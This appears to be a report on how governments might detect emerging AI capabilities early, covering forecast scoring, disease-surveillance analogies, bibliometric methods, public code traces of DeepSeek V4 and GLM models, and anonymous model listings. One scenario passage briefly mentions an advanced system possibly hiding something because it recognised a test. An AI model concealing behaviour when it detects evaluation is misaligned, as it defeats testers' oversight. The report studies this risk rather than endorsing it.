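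Task length rose from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months, a 180-fold increase, which means it doubled about every three months. The statement about agents gave no indication of this pace. It was true in a way, because substantial research did take place, but it would have been equally true if capable agents had arrived in 2025 or 2040, and a minister could easily have read it as a reason not to hurry.

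The experts' view of open-source models was correct but less reassuring than it sounds, because the gap in hacking ability was only months by mid-2026. The paper also misjudged where new competitors would come from. It predicted that a few more companies, possibly including Amazon and Apple, would enter the market within 18 months, but it named no Chinese developers. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, within that period.

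The paper doesn't test public-source scanning on its own, because officials combined desk research with interviews of more than 50 experts. They thanked Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, as well as staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of the foresight may have come from people who could see unreleased models. The Government Office for Science warned that developers may be more certain about their next models than outsiders are.

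Nor can the paper be given an overall accuracy score, because most of its statements have no probabilities. A common measure for forecasts is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The paper did call it "almost certain" that frontier models would get more capable over the next few years, provided that developers still had the data, computing power, money and skills. Read as 95%, that scores (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, which is almost perfect. Now imagine a forecaster who in October 2023 gave a 30% chance to models finishing 12-hour tasks by February 2026. That forecaster would score (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, which is far worse, and yet the forecast would have been much more useful to a security agency. Brier scores are only a fair comparison between people who answer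 the same questions, and a unit can always do well by choosing easy ones.

Other statements in the paper cannot be scored. For example, its experts' estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or beats humans at most mental tasks) would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never.

### Why the AI 2030 scenarios have no score

The same paper contained short versions of five scenarios for 2030, including one in which autonomous agents surprise the world and one in which AI disappoints. To create them, officials chose five major uncertainties, such as capability and safety, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed the internally inconsistent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

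That vote is one reason the scenarios can't be scored as forecasts. Experts were choosing a useful spread of futures, and an unlikely scenario that exposes a weakness in policy may deserve a place more than a likely one that everybody has already planned for. The scenarios also leave out new action by the UK government, so that departments can test their own policies against them. A scenario that leads the government to prevent a harm was useful even though it didn't come true.

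The updated set from June 2026 has six uncertainties and five new scenarios, from Slow Burn, where progress slows, to Take-Off, where it accelerates rapidly and poorly controlled systems pose severe risks. The Government Office for Science says that the real future will include elements of each and may move from one to another, but it gives no likelihoods. The scenarios cover three levels of AI capability: AI outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks, matches most people at most of them, or beats experts at nearly all of them. It is hard to imagine an outcome in 2030 that would fall outside that range and show that the set was wrong.

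Parts of different 2023 scenarios have come true together. In the scenario about surprising agents, open-source developers achieved the breakthrough in the late 2020s, but capable agents arrived sooner. In another, set near 2030, evaluators couldn't tell whether an advanced system was hiding something because it recognised the test. Testers were already worrying about this in 2026.

The Bank of England's evaluators heard from practitioners that scenarios let an organisation prepare responses without first agreeing on which future is most likely, and so react faster once events become clear. Practitioners also choose indicators in advance that would show a scenario starting to happen, and these could contribute to early warning. For example, analysts could decide today that if leading models finish week-long tasks half the time by mid-2027, departments should start planning for Take-Off. Unlike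 the scenario, this indicator has a date and a threshold, so people can check whether it was any good. The Office could also give each of its three capability groups a probability and compare those probabilities with the result in 2030.

### What disease surveillance has measured

Public-source scanning is better documented in public health. ProMED is an email service on which expert moderators post outbreak reports. Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) and the American system HealthMap search news and other online reports, and the World Health Organization (WHO) runs a similar platform called Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS). Outbreaks are common and laboratories can confirm them, so researchers have been able to count how often such systems are right.

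*Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems Integrated in the Early Alerting and Reporting Project* (Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues, 2013) compared signals from a group of systems, including ProMED, GPHIN and HealthMap, with actual H5N1 bird flu events in March 2010. On average, the systems detected an event 10.2 days before WHO or the World Organisation for Animal Health officially reported it (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 13.8 days). Individual systems detected between 38% and 72% of events, and together they detected 93%.

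The systems also produced many false leads. Their precision, the share of signals that pointed to a real event, ranged from 3% to 24%. At 24%, an analyst checks about four signals for each real event, and at 3% about 33. Checking a news report may take a few minutes or a phone call, but testing an AI model properly takes at least a week. At the same precision, an AI institute would therefore spend between one and eight months on each real discovery. The study covered one disease in one month, so the figures could easily differ for other diseases.

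The ten-day lead is also measured to the date of official publication, the same generous end point that makes AI scanning look good. Officials can know about an outbreak before they publish, as happened with COVID-19. On 30 December 2019, ProMED posted a report about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, six days before WHO published its first outbreak notice on 5 January 2020. But the post drew on an urgent notice from Wuhan's health authority, so local officials already knew. WHO learned of the cluster on 31 December, partly because EIOS picked up the ProMED report.

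In this work, combined systems found more events than any single system, so it makes sense for AI scanners to monitor preprints, code and forums together. Expert moderators can also discard weak reports before they reach officials. A scanner could log every AI alarm with its date, the model and the exact ability claimed, then mark it true or false when a formal evaluation appears. Keeping this log would take little effort, and after a few years it would provide the precision figures that foresight units lack.

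WHO's powers are harder to copy. Under the International Health Regulations, it can act on unofficial reports and ask a country to verify them. The country must give a first reply within 24 hours. AI companies have no comparable international duty to respond when someone finds a worrying post about one of their models.

The biggest difference between disease outbreaks and AI capability jumps is where they happen. An outbreak makes people ill in homes and hospitals, where doctors, relatives and reporters notice even if the government wants it kept quiet. As it grows, it produces more evidence each day. A model in training sits on a company's computers, where outsiders can't see it gain a new hacking ability. Bird flu also produced enough events in one month for a statistical study, whereas CAISI published only six reports on Chinese models in the year to September 2026.

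The comparison with disease surveillance works better after a model is released, especially if its weights are open. Thousands of people can then run the model independently, much as many hospitals can see cases of the same disease, and no single company can keep their results private. Before release, outside scanners have to rely on insiders who decide to talk or on indirect traces such as research papers, code and job advertisements.

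## Can statistics on papers and preprints reveal a capability before it arrives?

Research papers are the easiest of these traces to count because their titles, abstracts, dates and citations are public and go back decades. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, can cover far more papers than anyone could read. This matters in AI, where Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* that the number of papers per month was doubling about every 23 months.

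A scanner can count words, group papers by their citations, predict which ideas researchers will combine next, or look for papers unlike any others. All of these methods forecast what researchers will write about, but they are less promising for forecasting what a model will be able to do.

### Bursts of words

The simplest method looks for words that suddenly become more common. Raw counts jump around too much from month to month, so Kleinberg (2002), in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, imagined a stream of papers that switches between two states. In the normal state a fraction p₀ of papers use the word, and in the burst state a higher fraction p₁ do. For conference titles he set p₁ at twice p₀. If r papers in a batch of d use the word, the evidence for a burst is

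r ln(p₁/p₀) + (d − r) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

Each paper with the word adds to this total, and each paper without it subtracts a little. Entering a burst also subtracts ln n, where n is the number of batches, so a blip doesn't count as a burst.

Suppose 1,000 AI papers appear each month. Ten of them use a certain phrase in each of the first ten months, then 16 in month 11 and 24 in month 12. Over the year, 140 of 12,000 papers use it, so p₀ is about 1.17% and p₁ about 2.33%. Month 12 scores

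24 × 0.693 − 976 × 0.0119 ≈ 5.0

The score passes the threshold for a burst, which is ln 12 or about 2.5, in month 12. A scanner who ran the calculation a month earlier would have got a score of about 0.5, below that month's threshold of 2.4, and found no burst, even though use of the phrase had already risen by 60%.

Kleinberg applied the method to every word in the titles from four computer science conferences. The bursts still under way when his data ended in 2001 included "web", "xml" and "mining", which were good picks. Other bursts only reflected style. "How" burst in the 1980s because titles like "How to construct random functions" were in fashion, and "base" did because authors used to write "database" as two words. Kleinberg was describing the past, so his paper has no forecasts to score.

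One of his bursts shows the main weakness of the approach. Use of the word "quantum" in titles at the theory conferences jumped in 1996. But Peter Shor had presented his quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers, which could break much of the encryption then in use, at one of those conferences in 1994. Shor's result added only one title to the data, and the burst came after other people had taken up the subject.

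### An intelligence agency tries to automate scanning

In 2010 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, planned a programme called FUSE that would cover every area of science and technology and process a month of new papers and patents in under 24 hours. Murdick (2010), in *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition*, told prospective contractors that analysts needed months to assess a single technical area.

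The software would read full texts and extract details such as methods, equipment, funders and the tone of citations. It would then look for patterns over time, such as a field's first dedicated conference, and give analysts a ranked list of emerging areas with the evidence for each. The approach rested on the hypothesis in IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)* that emerging technologies leave discernible traces in public papers and patents.

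IARPA planned to test the software on case studies of technical areas that had or hadn't taken off since 1980, and to have experts review the top of each ranked list. By the middle of the second phase, the experts were supposed to find more than 60% of the top nominations worth a closer look, and by the end of that phase, more than 80%. The target was 70% for the final phase, which covered technologies that combine distant fields. A system could meet these targets by nominating topics that were already famous, because the experts would judge whether a topic deserved attention, not whether the software had spotted it early.

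FUSE ran from 2011 to 2017, and teams led by Columbia University, Raytheon BBN and SRI International worked on English and Chinese texts. IARPA's page on the programme gives no scores, so it is unclear whether the teams met the targets. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) write in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* that the hardest problem in FUSE was finding a defensible way to measure performance. The teams compared their rankings with expert opinion and with how often people later used the terms they had picked. Tiny counts distorted the growth rates, and information from later years leaked into the training data.

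### Which research communities will grow

After consulting potential users, the people behind FUSE borrowed a yardstick from weather forecasting, the critical success index:

CSI = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

Klavans and colleagues set a pass mark of 25% for predicting, three years ahead, which areas of research would grow exceptionally fast. Forecasters score about the same when they predict major storms three days ahead. About one in three of their warnings is correct, and they catch about half the storms. For every six storms, they issue nine warnings, with three correct predictions, six false alarms and three missed storms. The score is the correct predictions divided by the total of all three, or 3 / (3 + 6 + 3) = 25%.

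They sorted tens of millions of papers into roughly 100,000 communities according to which papers cite which. Growth was exceptional if a community's share of all papers rose by at least 8% a year, or about 26% over three years. They measured it from the community's previous peak, so that recovery from a dip wouldn't count. The score that best predicted such growth was

0.292 × stage + 0.473 × youth + 0.100 × shift + 0.113 × prominence

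A community scores higher on stage the more recently its share peaked, and higher on youth the newer its papers are. Shift measures whether its authors have started citing newer work than before, and prominence counts its papers in 250 leading journals. In other words, young communities that are already rising tend to keep rising. *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* likewise found recent growth among the most useful predictors in medicine.

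In computing, the forecasts made from 2014 data identified 65% of the communities that later grew exceptionally, and 43% of the forecasts were right, giving a CSI of about 35%. The method did much better than picking communities at random, which would have been right about 5% of the time. Eight of its top ten picks in computing, including software-defined networks and the internet of things, met the growth threshold.

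None of those ten was about neural networks, though the deep learning boom was well under way by 2014. The top ten in the forecast from 2018 data for a group of AI topics included image captioning and generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing realistic images. The entry closest to today's chatbots was "word embedding", the representation of words as lists of numbers. Google had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI had released its first GPT in June 2018. Some papers that built on them may have been in the word-embedding community, but a minister could not have learned about machines that write code from that label.

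The method also has trouble with small communities, where a new ability is likely to start. It passed the 25% mark only when Klavans and colleagues left out communities with fewer than 20 papers a year. They also advise against using bibliometrics to look less than two years ahead, because publication takes too long. A CAISI report, by comparison, usually follows a Chinese model's release within five weeks. Cluster forecasting therefore belongs with the long-range work of foresight units, where it is valuable because people can score its forecasts. However, it produces long lists. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* applied the method to 55,975 communities and forecast extreme growth for 3–4% of them, or around 2,000 topics.

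### New combinations of old ideas

Many new technologies combine ideas that researchers had kept apart, and Krenn and colleagues tried to predict such combinations in AI. They turned 143,000 papers from 1992 to 2020 into a network of 64,719 concepts, linking any two that appeared in the same title or abstract. The task was to predict which unlinked pairs would become linked within one, three or five years.

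Each method's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen pair that did link above one that didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best methods reached 0.93, and 0.995 for pairs that went on to appear together in at least three papers. The scores are high partly because popular concepts tend to link with other concepts sooner or later. A formula that only added the two concepts' existing link counts did better than some of the trained models.

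An AUC of 0.93 can also produce mostly false alarms, because only 1–3% of the unlinked pairs ever link. If 2% of 10 million pairs will link, a typical cut-off at that AUC would catch 85% of the true links (170,000) and wrongly flag 15% of the other pairs (1.47 million), so only about one in ten flagged pairs would link. An analyst could read only the top of the list, where the hit rate is higher, but those are also the pairs an expert would be most likely to guess.

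A new link may also have little influence. In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) used a model to predict which untried pairs of concepts in optics and quantum physics would collect a given number of citations within three years, mostly with an AUC above 0.9. But when they tested it only on pairs that did end up linked, separating those with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer, the AUC fell to about 0.67. Much of the model's success had come from predicting whether a link would exist at all. Its top-ranked pair, out of some 694 million untried ones, was "renewable energy" and "cancer cell", which Gu and Krenn call a very high-risk bet.

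### Papers that fit nowhere

Outlier detection could, in principle, identify an emerging topic from a single document. Software converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and then groups neighbouring texts into topics. It sets aside texts that fit no topic as noise. Most of these stay noise, but a few become the first members of a new topic. Zve, Bourgne and Ganascia (2026), in *Predicting Emerging Topics from Outliers*, tried to predict which texts would do so on the day they appeared.

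The study used French news about hydrogen energy and climate change from spring 2025. It measured how far each outlier lay from existing topics and how empty the space around it was. A classifier trained on earlier articles and tested on the following week's had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.76 for hydrogen and 0.80 for climate. Flagging every outlier would have scored 0.29 and 0.14. An article's position mattered far more than its wording or how people shared it on social media.

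In one example, an article about storing hydrogen in German salt caverns appeared on 25 April, and a topic on underground storage formed on 9 May. A two-week lead would be useful for AI. But five articles were enough to form a topic, and the test excluded articles that the 11 embedding models disagreed about, which a real scanner would have to include. Preprints across all of AI also vary much more than news about hydrogen, so the scores may not apply to them. Even if they did, an alert would show only that someone had written something unusual. A person would still have to read the paper to find out whether the idea worked, and some preprints turn out to be wrong.

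The published results of these methods aren't directly comparable, but side by side they show how differently each group defined success.

| Method | Data | How far ahead | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word bursts (Kleinberg) | Conference titles, 1969–2001 | Describes the past | No score | None |
| Growing communities (Klavans and colleagues) | 38.7 million papers | 3 years | 43% precision and 65% recall in computing | About 5% precision |
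| New links (Krenn and colleagues) | 143,000 AI papers | 1, 3 or 5 years | AUC up to 0.93 | 0.5 |
| Influential links (Gu and Krenn) | 21 million papers | 3 years | AUC mostly above 0.9, but 0.67 among pairs that do link | 0.5 |
| Outliers (Zve and colleagues) | 4,061 news articles | Days to weeks | F1 of 0.76 and 0.80 | 0.29 and 0.14 |

### Asking language models to forecast research

Language models can read papers, not just count them, and since 2025 several groups have tested them as forecasters. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models recent papers on one of 52 AI topics and asked for five research ideas. A second model then checked whether any of the ideas matched papers from the next three to four months. The best system had at least one match in 95% of 624 trials.

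That system ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, yet it outperformed OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4.1, which scored 76% with the same method. Li and colleagues found that the Qwen model's ideas were broader, which made them easier to match, but couldn't say how much of its lead this explained. A scanner could predict "new work on AI and hacking" every quarter and nearly always be right, but the prediction would be too broad to be useful.

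More precise forecasts are much harder. In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models the key references of a real paper and asked them to write its title and abstract. GPT-5 averaged 5.6 on a 1-to-10 scale of similarity to the real title and abstract, while submitting one of the references would have scored 4.3. The team also used models to generate a year of imaginary AI papers, which were less varied and less novel than the real ones, a serious drawback in a system meant to warn of surprises.

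Predicting which experiments will succeed comes closer to predicting a capability. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of competing ideas, such as two ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Ordinary models did no better than chance. The team then trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier comparisons and gave it a literature search tool, and it chose correctly 77% of the time. On a harder set of 45 pairs, it got 64% right, while panels of five human experts got 49%. The difference is only seven pairs (29 against 22), so the size of the gap is uncertain.

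By October 2026, a model without special training could do something similar. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how proposed changes to AI systems would affect their performance. The correlation between its ranking of the changes and the real ranking (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship) averaged 0.51 without experimental records and 0.77 with records of earlier experiments on the same system.

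Those records came from a collection that took more than 171,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Leading developers have far larger collections and keep most of them private, so this kind of forecasting probably helps them more than it helps outsiders. *TasteVal* (2026), which asks models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, also lets the models see earlier results from the same project. Outsiders can still use records from other systems, which raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test by Wang and colleagues. But most of the experiments made small changes to small models, and forecasting those results well doesn't show that anyone could foresee a sudden dangerous ability in a large model.

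### Could papers have predicted reasoning models?

OpenAI's o1, released in preview on 12 September 2024, is a good test case because much of the research behind such models was public. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to reason at length. The model writes out long attempts at problems with checkable answers, and training rewards those that reach the correct answer. Over many rounds, the model gets better at checking its own steps and trying another approach when one fails. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 12% for its earlier model, GPT-4o. DeepSeek trained R1 in a similar way and released it four months after o1.

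The relevant papers go back more than two years. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that models solve more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. That March, Eric Zelikman and colleagues described STaR, which trains a model on its own written reasoning when that reasoning leads to a correct answer. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* used a second model to grade each step of a solution.

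In February 2024, DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm that the company later used for R1. In August, five weeks before o1's release, Charlie Snell and colleagues reported that on some problems a small model with extra computing time could beat one 14 times its size.

A scanner using burst detection would probably have noticed "chain-of-thought" in 2023, along with "agents" and "retrieval-augmented generation", but couldn't have told from the counts which of these was about to produce a jump. Cluster forecasting might have correctly predicted from 2022 data that there would be many more papers on reasoning by 2025, but it couldn't have predicted when the jump would happen or how large it would be.

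Link prediction would have been little help in forecasting o1. "Reinforcement learning" and "language model" had already appeared together in abstracts before 2020, so there was no new link to predict, and "chain-of-thought" was too recent to be in Krenn and colleagues' list of concepts. Li and colleagues' earliest forecasts date from just before o1, but their test credits a forecast only if it matches a paper, and OpenAI launched o1 without publishing a paper on how it had trained the model.

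Someone who read the papers could have learned more from them than from any of the statistics. By late August 2024, a careful reader could have said that several laboratories were training models on their own reasoning and that extra thinking time seemed to improve results. That was good evidence of where research was heading, but not of how capable the models would become, because the published gains were modest. In *DeepSeekMath*, for instance, reinforcement learning raised the score on a standard mathematics benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%, and nobody could have predicted a rise from 12% to 74% from that.

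Journalists provided a more specific hint. In July 2024 Reuters, citing a source and an internal document, reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project code-named Strawberry. On release day, OpenAI published the first solid public evidence of what o1 could do, along with a system card that rated the model a medium risk for help with chemical and biological weapons. Papers therefore indicated the direction of research long before OpenAI's own formal evaluation, but they gave no earlier evidence of the capability.

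Papers were more useful for anticipating R1. o1 had already shown that the approach worked, so the question was who would reproduce it. *DeepSeekMath* was a good reason to consider DeepSeek a candidate. The company released a public preview of R1 on 20 November 2024, two months before the full release and 314 days before CAISI published its evaluation, although most of the 314-day gap reflects CAISI's late start. Published methods may generally be a better guide to who can catch up than to who will reach a capability first.

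### Slow citations and unpublished work

Citations take time to build up, which limits every method that depends on them. The AI papers in Ajith and colleagues' collection gained an average of 5.6 citations in their first 12 months. A paper usually has almost no citations in its first few weeks, and a developer may release two more models before they accumulate.

The larger problem is that some work is never published. In Klavans and colleagues' 2018 forecast, Google's parent company, Alphabet, was the most prolific publisher in three of the top ten AI communities, and Microsoft in a fourth. Five years later, OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. These examples don't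 show how much work is withheld overall, and the same companies still publish a good deal on other subjects. But they involve the work most useful to horizon scanners, and with a six-month delay, a new method can reach customers before it reaches the literature.

Bibliometrics should therefore work better on developers that still publish their methods, as DeepSeek did when it released R1. Published methods partly make up for how little Chinese developers publish about safety testing, since a scanner can at least see what they are trying to build.

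A halt in publication can also be a signal. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. It is harder to draw such conclusions about AI companies, because they have stopped publishing on so many subjects at once. A scanner might learn more when a research team that has published steadily on one narrow subject stops, but its members may only have changed jobs.

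## What do code repositories and job postings give away?

A company that stops publishing its research still has to run its models and hire people, and both can leave public traces, sometimes months before a launch.

### Why new models show up in public code

To use an open-weight model, people need an inference library, software that loads the trained parameters onto chips and produces answers. vLLM and SGLang are two such libraries, and anyone can read their code. A library can only run designs its code supports, so when a developer changes how a model stores or processes text, somebody has to write new code. Vultr, a cloud computing company, warns that versions of vLLM before 0.16.0 fail on Z.ai's GLM-5 with an "unrecognized architecture" error.

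Developers want customers to be able to use a model on launch day, so work to support it in open-source libraries often starts before then. Programmers usually submit this work as a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can read before the library's maintainers accept it. According to BestHub's *Inside GLM-5*, people found GLM-5's design in a vLLM pull request before Z.ai announced the model. They learned that it had 745 billion parameters and a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of about 202,000 tokens. BestHub's article is a repost and a weak source by itself, but its context window figure agrees with the official 200,000 tokens cited in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026).

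Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their closed models on their own servers, so they don't need outsiders to add support. Watching these libraries therefore mainly provides information about open-weight models.

Even for open-weight models, new code points to a new design rather than a new ability. GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but the two share a base model, so software that ran the old one probably needed little change to run the new one. GLM-5.3-Flash, a variant with a new design, did need new code, according to vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Flash*. A scanner watching vLLM would probably have seen more sign of the Flash variant than of GLM-5.3, which CAISI judged the best open-weight model at hacking so far.

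### The long wait for DeepSeek V4

Public signs of DeepSeek's V4 began appearing more than three months before its release. On 9 January 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek would soon release a new flagship model with strong coding ability. CGTN's *DeepSeek to launch coding-focused AI model, the Information reports* (2026) gave the expected date as mid-February and reported that tests by DeepSeek's employees suggested V4 could beat Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models at coding. Reuters could not immediately verify any of this.

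Eleven days later, developers noticed an unfamiliar name, MODEL1, in FlashMLA, one of DeepSeek's public code libraries. AI CERTs' *DeepSeek’s Silent MODEL1 Reveal Sparks Industry Debate* dates the code changes to 20 and 21 January. *DeepSeek reveals MODEL1 architecture in GitHub update ahead of V4* (Gülen, 2026) reports 28 mentions of the name across 114 files. TechNode reported that MODEL1 appeared alongside "V32", the label for DeepSeek V3.2, and that the two handled memory differently, which suggested a separate design.

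The memory in question is the KV cache, where a model stores some numbers for each token it reads so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new word. FlashMLA's code sets aside 656 bytes per entry for V3.2 and 584 for MODEL1, or 11% less. In the MODEL1 format, 64 of the numbers have 16-bit precision and the rest have 8-bit. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), later described a matching layout, so MODEL1 was very probably V4.

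But even on memory, the code showed only part of what had changed. At a million tokens, V4 Pro's cache is 10% the size of V3.2's. Most of the saving comes from merging the entries for many tokens into one, which nobody could have inferred from the size of an entry. Developers also guessed that V4 would use two techniques from recent DeepSeek papers, mHC (a way to keep training stable) and Engram (a memory module). The technical report lists mHC among V4's main upgrades, but not Engram.

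DeepSeek did not release V4 in mid-February. On 3 April The Information reported that V4 was likely to arrive within weeks and would run on Huawei's latest chips. On 16 April DeepSeek added new code to DeepGEMM, another of its public libraries, and the technical report later cited that code as part of V4's software. DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*. CAISI published its evaluation on 1 May.

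| Date in 2026 | Public sign | Days before release | Days before CAISI's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Press report on V4, with leaked test results | 105 | 112 |
| 20 January | MODEL1 in FlashMLA | 94 | 101 |
| 3 April | Press report that V4 is weeks away | 21 | 28 |
| 16 April | New code in DeepGEMM | 8 | 15 |
| 24 April | Release, with DeepSeek's own scores | 0 | 7 |

If any trace of the model counts, MODEL1 has a lead time of 101 days, far longer than the ten-day lead that disease surveillance systems had over official reports of bird flu. But it showed only that V4 existed, which the press had already reported. The code mainly supported that anonymously sourced story with evidence from DeepSeek itself. It did not correct the expected release date, which was nearly ten weeks too early. An institute that had reserved staff and computers for mid-February would have had to hold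 them until late April.

The code contained no evidence of how well V4 could hack or do anything else. A careful reader could have inferred at most that DeepSeek wanted to process long inputs with less compute. That would help attackers' tools, which have to keep track of long tasks, but it would also help software that reads contracts.

### What V4 could actually do

The first public scores for V4 came with its release, a week before CAISI's report, and made the model look better than CAISI found it to be. The two-month lag on the tests DeepSeek chose put V4 about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, while the eight-month lag CAISI measured put it about level with GPT-5. DeepSeek itself wrote that V4's reasoning trailed the leading models by three to six months.

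Much of the disagreement comes down to which tests people choose. CAISI's results for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 include the following:

| Test | Subject | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | V4's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | +5 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | −5 |
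| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% | 46% | −14 |
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% | −16 |

V4 kept up with Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science but was well behind in hacking and on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. Private tests are harder to train for, whether deliberately or by accident. CAISI also committed to its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones V4 did badly on. CAISI's estimate is therefore the better guide to how well V4 would do on unfamiliar work.

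The leaked claim from January also looks too generous. DeepSeek wrote in its technical report that V4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an internal evaluation of agents and approached the level of Opus 4.5. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so even by DeepSeek's own account, V4 hadn't quite reached the best Claude model available when the story leaked. The employees may have used different tests or measured only coding.

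Someone who believed the leak might have warned in January that China was about to release an open-weight model as good at hacking as the best American ones. That warning would have been a false alarm. People had correctly predicted V4's existence, but it scored 32% on CAISI's hacking test, the same as GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, while GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

The developer's announcement of GLM-5.3 was a useful early warning. A developer's claims can evidently be too high, too low or about right, and outsiders can't tell which until they run the model.

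### Unnamed models

Outsiders can sometimes run a model before they know who made it. Developers put unreleased models online under codenames, often for free, to get feedback from real users without much publicity. Many appear on OpenRouter, a platform that gives programmers access to models from many companies. Xi counted 20 such cases from nine companies in 2025 and 2026. They include closed models, which leave no trace in public inference libraries. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for instance, first appeared as "Quasar Alpha".

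GLM-5 appeared on OpenRouter as "Pony Alpha" on 6 February 2026. According to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, the model processed more than 40 billion tokens on its first day, while users wondered whether it was DeepSeek V4, a Claude model or xAI's next Grok. They soon concluded that it came from Z.ai, partly because its replies to certain prompts identified it as GLM and partly because Z.ai had already said that GLM-5 was due around then.

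Developers guessed wrong about the next unnamed model, Hunter Alpha, which appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March. A week later, *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (Baptista, 2026), published by Reuters, reported that they suspected it was DeepSeek V4. That same day it turned out to be the work of Xiaomi, a maker of phones and electric cars, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*. RTHK's *Xiaomi admits being behind mystery AI model 'ambush'* (2026) describes Hunter Alpha as unusual for combining a million-token context window with reasoning and free access. The large window was poor evidence that the model was V4, although it fitted reports that V4 would handle very long prompts. By August, 48 of the 422 models on OpenRouter had exactly the same context window.

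Xi developed a more careful method and tried it on Ox Alpha, an anonymous model that appeared on 20 August 2026. Xi first narrowed the candidates by their listed settings. Of the 48 models with Ox Alpha's context window, six had the same maximum answer length. Three of those, Ox Alpha itself and two GLM listings, also had the same reasoning settings.

Xi then compared tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Models from different families usually split text differently, and OpenRouter shows how many tokens each request used. The count also includes any hidden instructions that the company adds to every request, so

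reported count = T(s) + T(u)

where T is the number of tokens, s is the hidden instructions and u is the user's text. If two models share a tokenizer, T(u) is the same for both and cancels out when one count is subtracted from the other. The difference should then be the same for a five-word question as for a five-page essay.

Ox Alpha's token count was 75 higher than GLM-5.3's on both short and long texts. Three unrelated models also differed from Ox Alpha by a constant or nearly constant amount on short questions, so testing only those questions would have produced three false matches. Xi ruled these models out because their differences varied by six to nine tokens across the full set of 20 texts. GLM-5.2 also passed because it shares GLM-5.3's tokenizer, so the settings were needed to tell the two versions apart.

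Xi's measurements date from 23 August, three days before Z.ai announced that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. This is encouraging, but it is one live case, and Xi kept dated logs rather than publishing a time-stamped prediction. Z.ai had also announced GLM-5.3 six days before Ox Alpha appeared, so it was an obvious candidate. The method works by matching an unknown model to a known relative, so a new developer's first model would match nothing.

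An unnamed model can still provide an early warning. Anyone with access can give it a hacking test, subject to the platform's rules, and a strong result would be a capability signal even if the developer never came forward. Of the traces discussed here, this is the only one that lets outsiders measure an ability before the official launch. Ox Alpha was online for only six days before Z.ai identified it, and Hunter Alpha for seven, about as long as CAISI's fastest evaluations took.

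The tested version may also differ from the final one. Polaris Alpha, which turned out to be OpenAI's GPT-5.1, had a listed context window of 262,144 tokens, compared with 400,000 for the released model. More importantly, developers choose which models to test this way, and a company worried about a model's hacking ability has good reason not to offer it to the public for free.

### Job postings at four Western companies

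Companies have to tell applicants something about the work, so job postings can show what they plan to build. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) covers the open positions at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. It sorts the postings by function and product, and compares some categories' shares with those of a year earlier.

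The biggest change was in sales and related work, which rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Research made up only 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Within sales, openings grew fastest for technical staff who help customers put AI to use, which suggests that many customers were finding this difficult.

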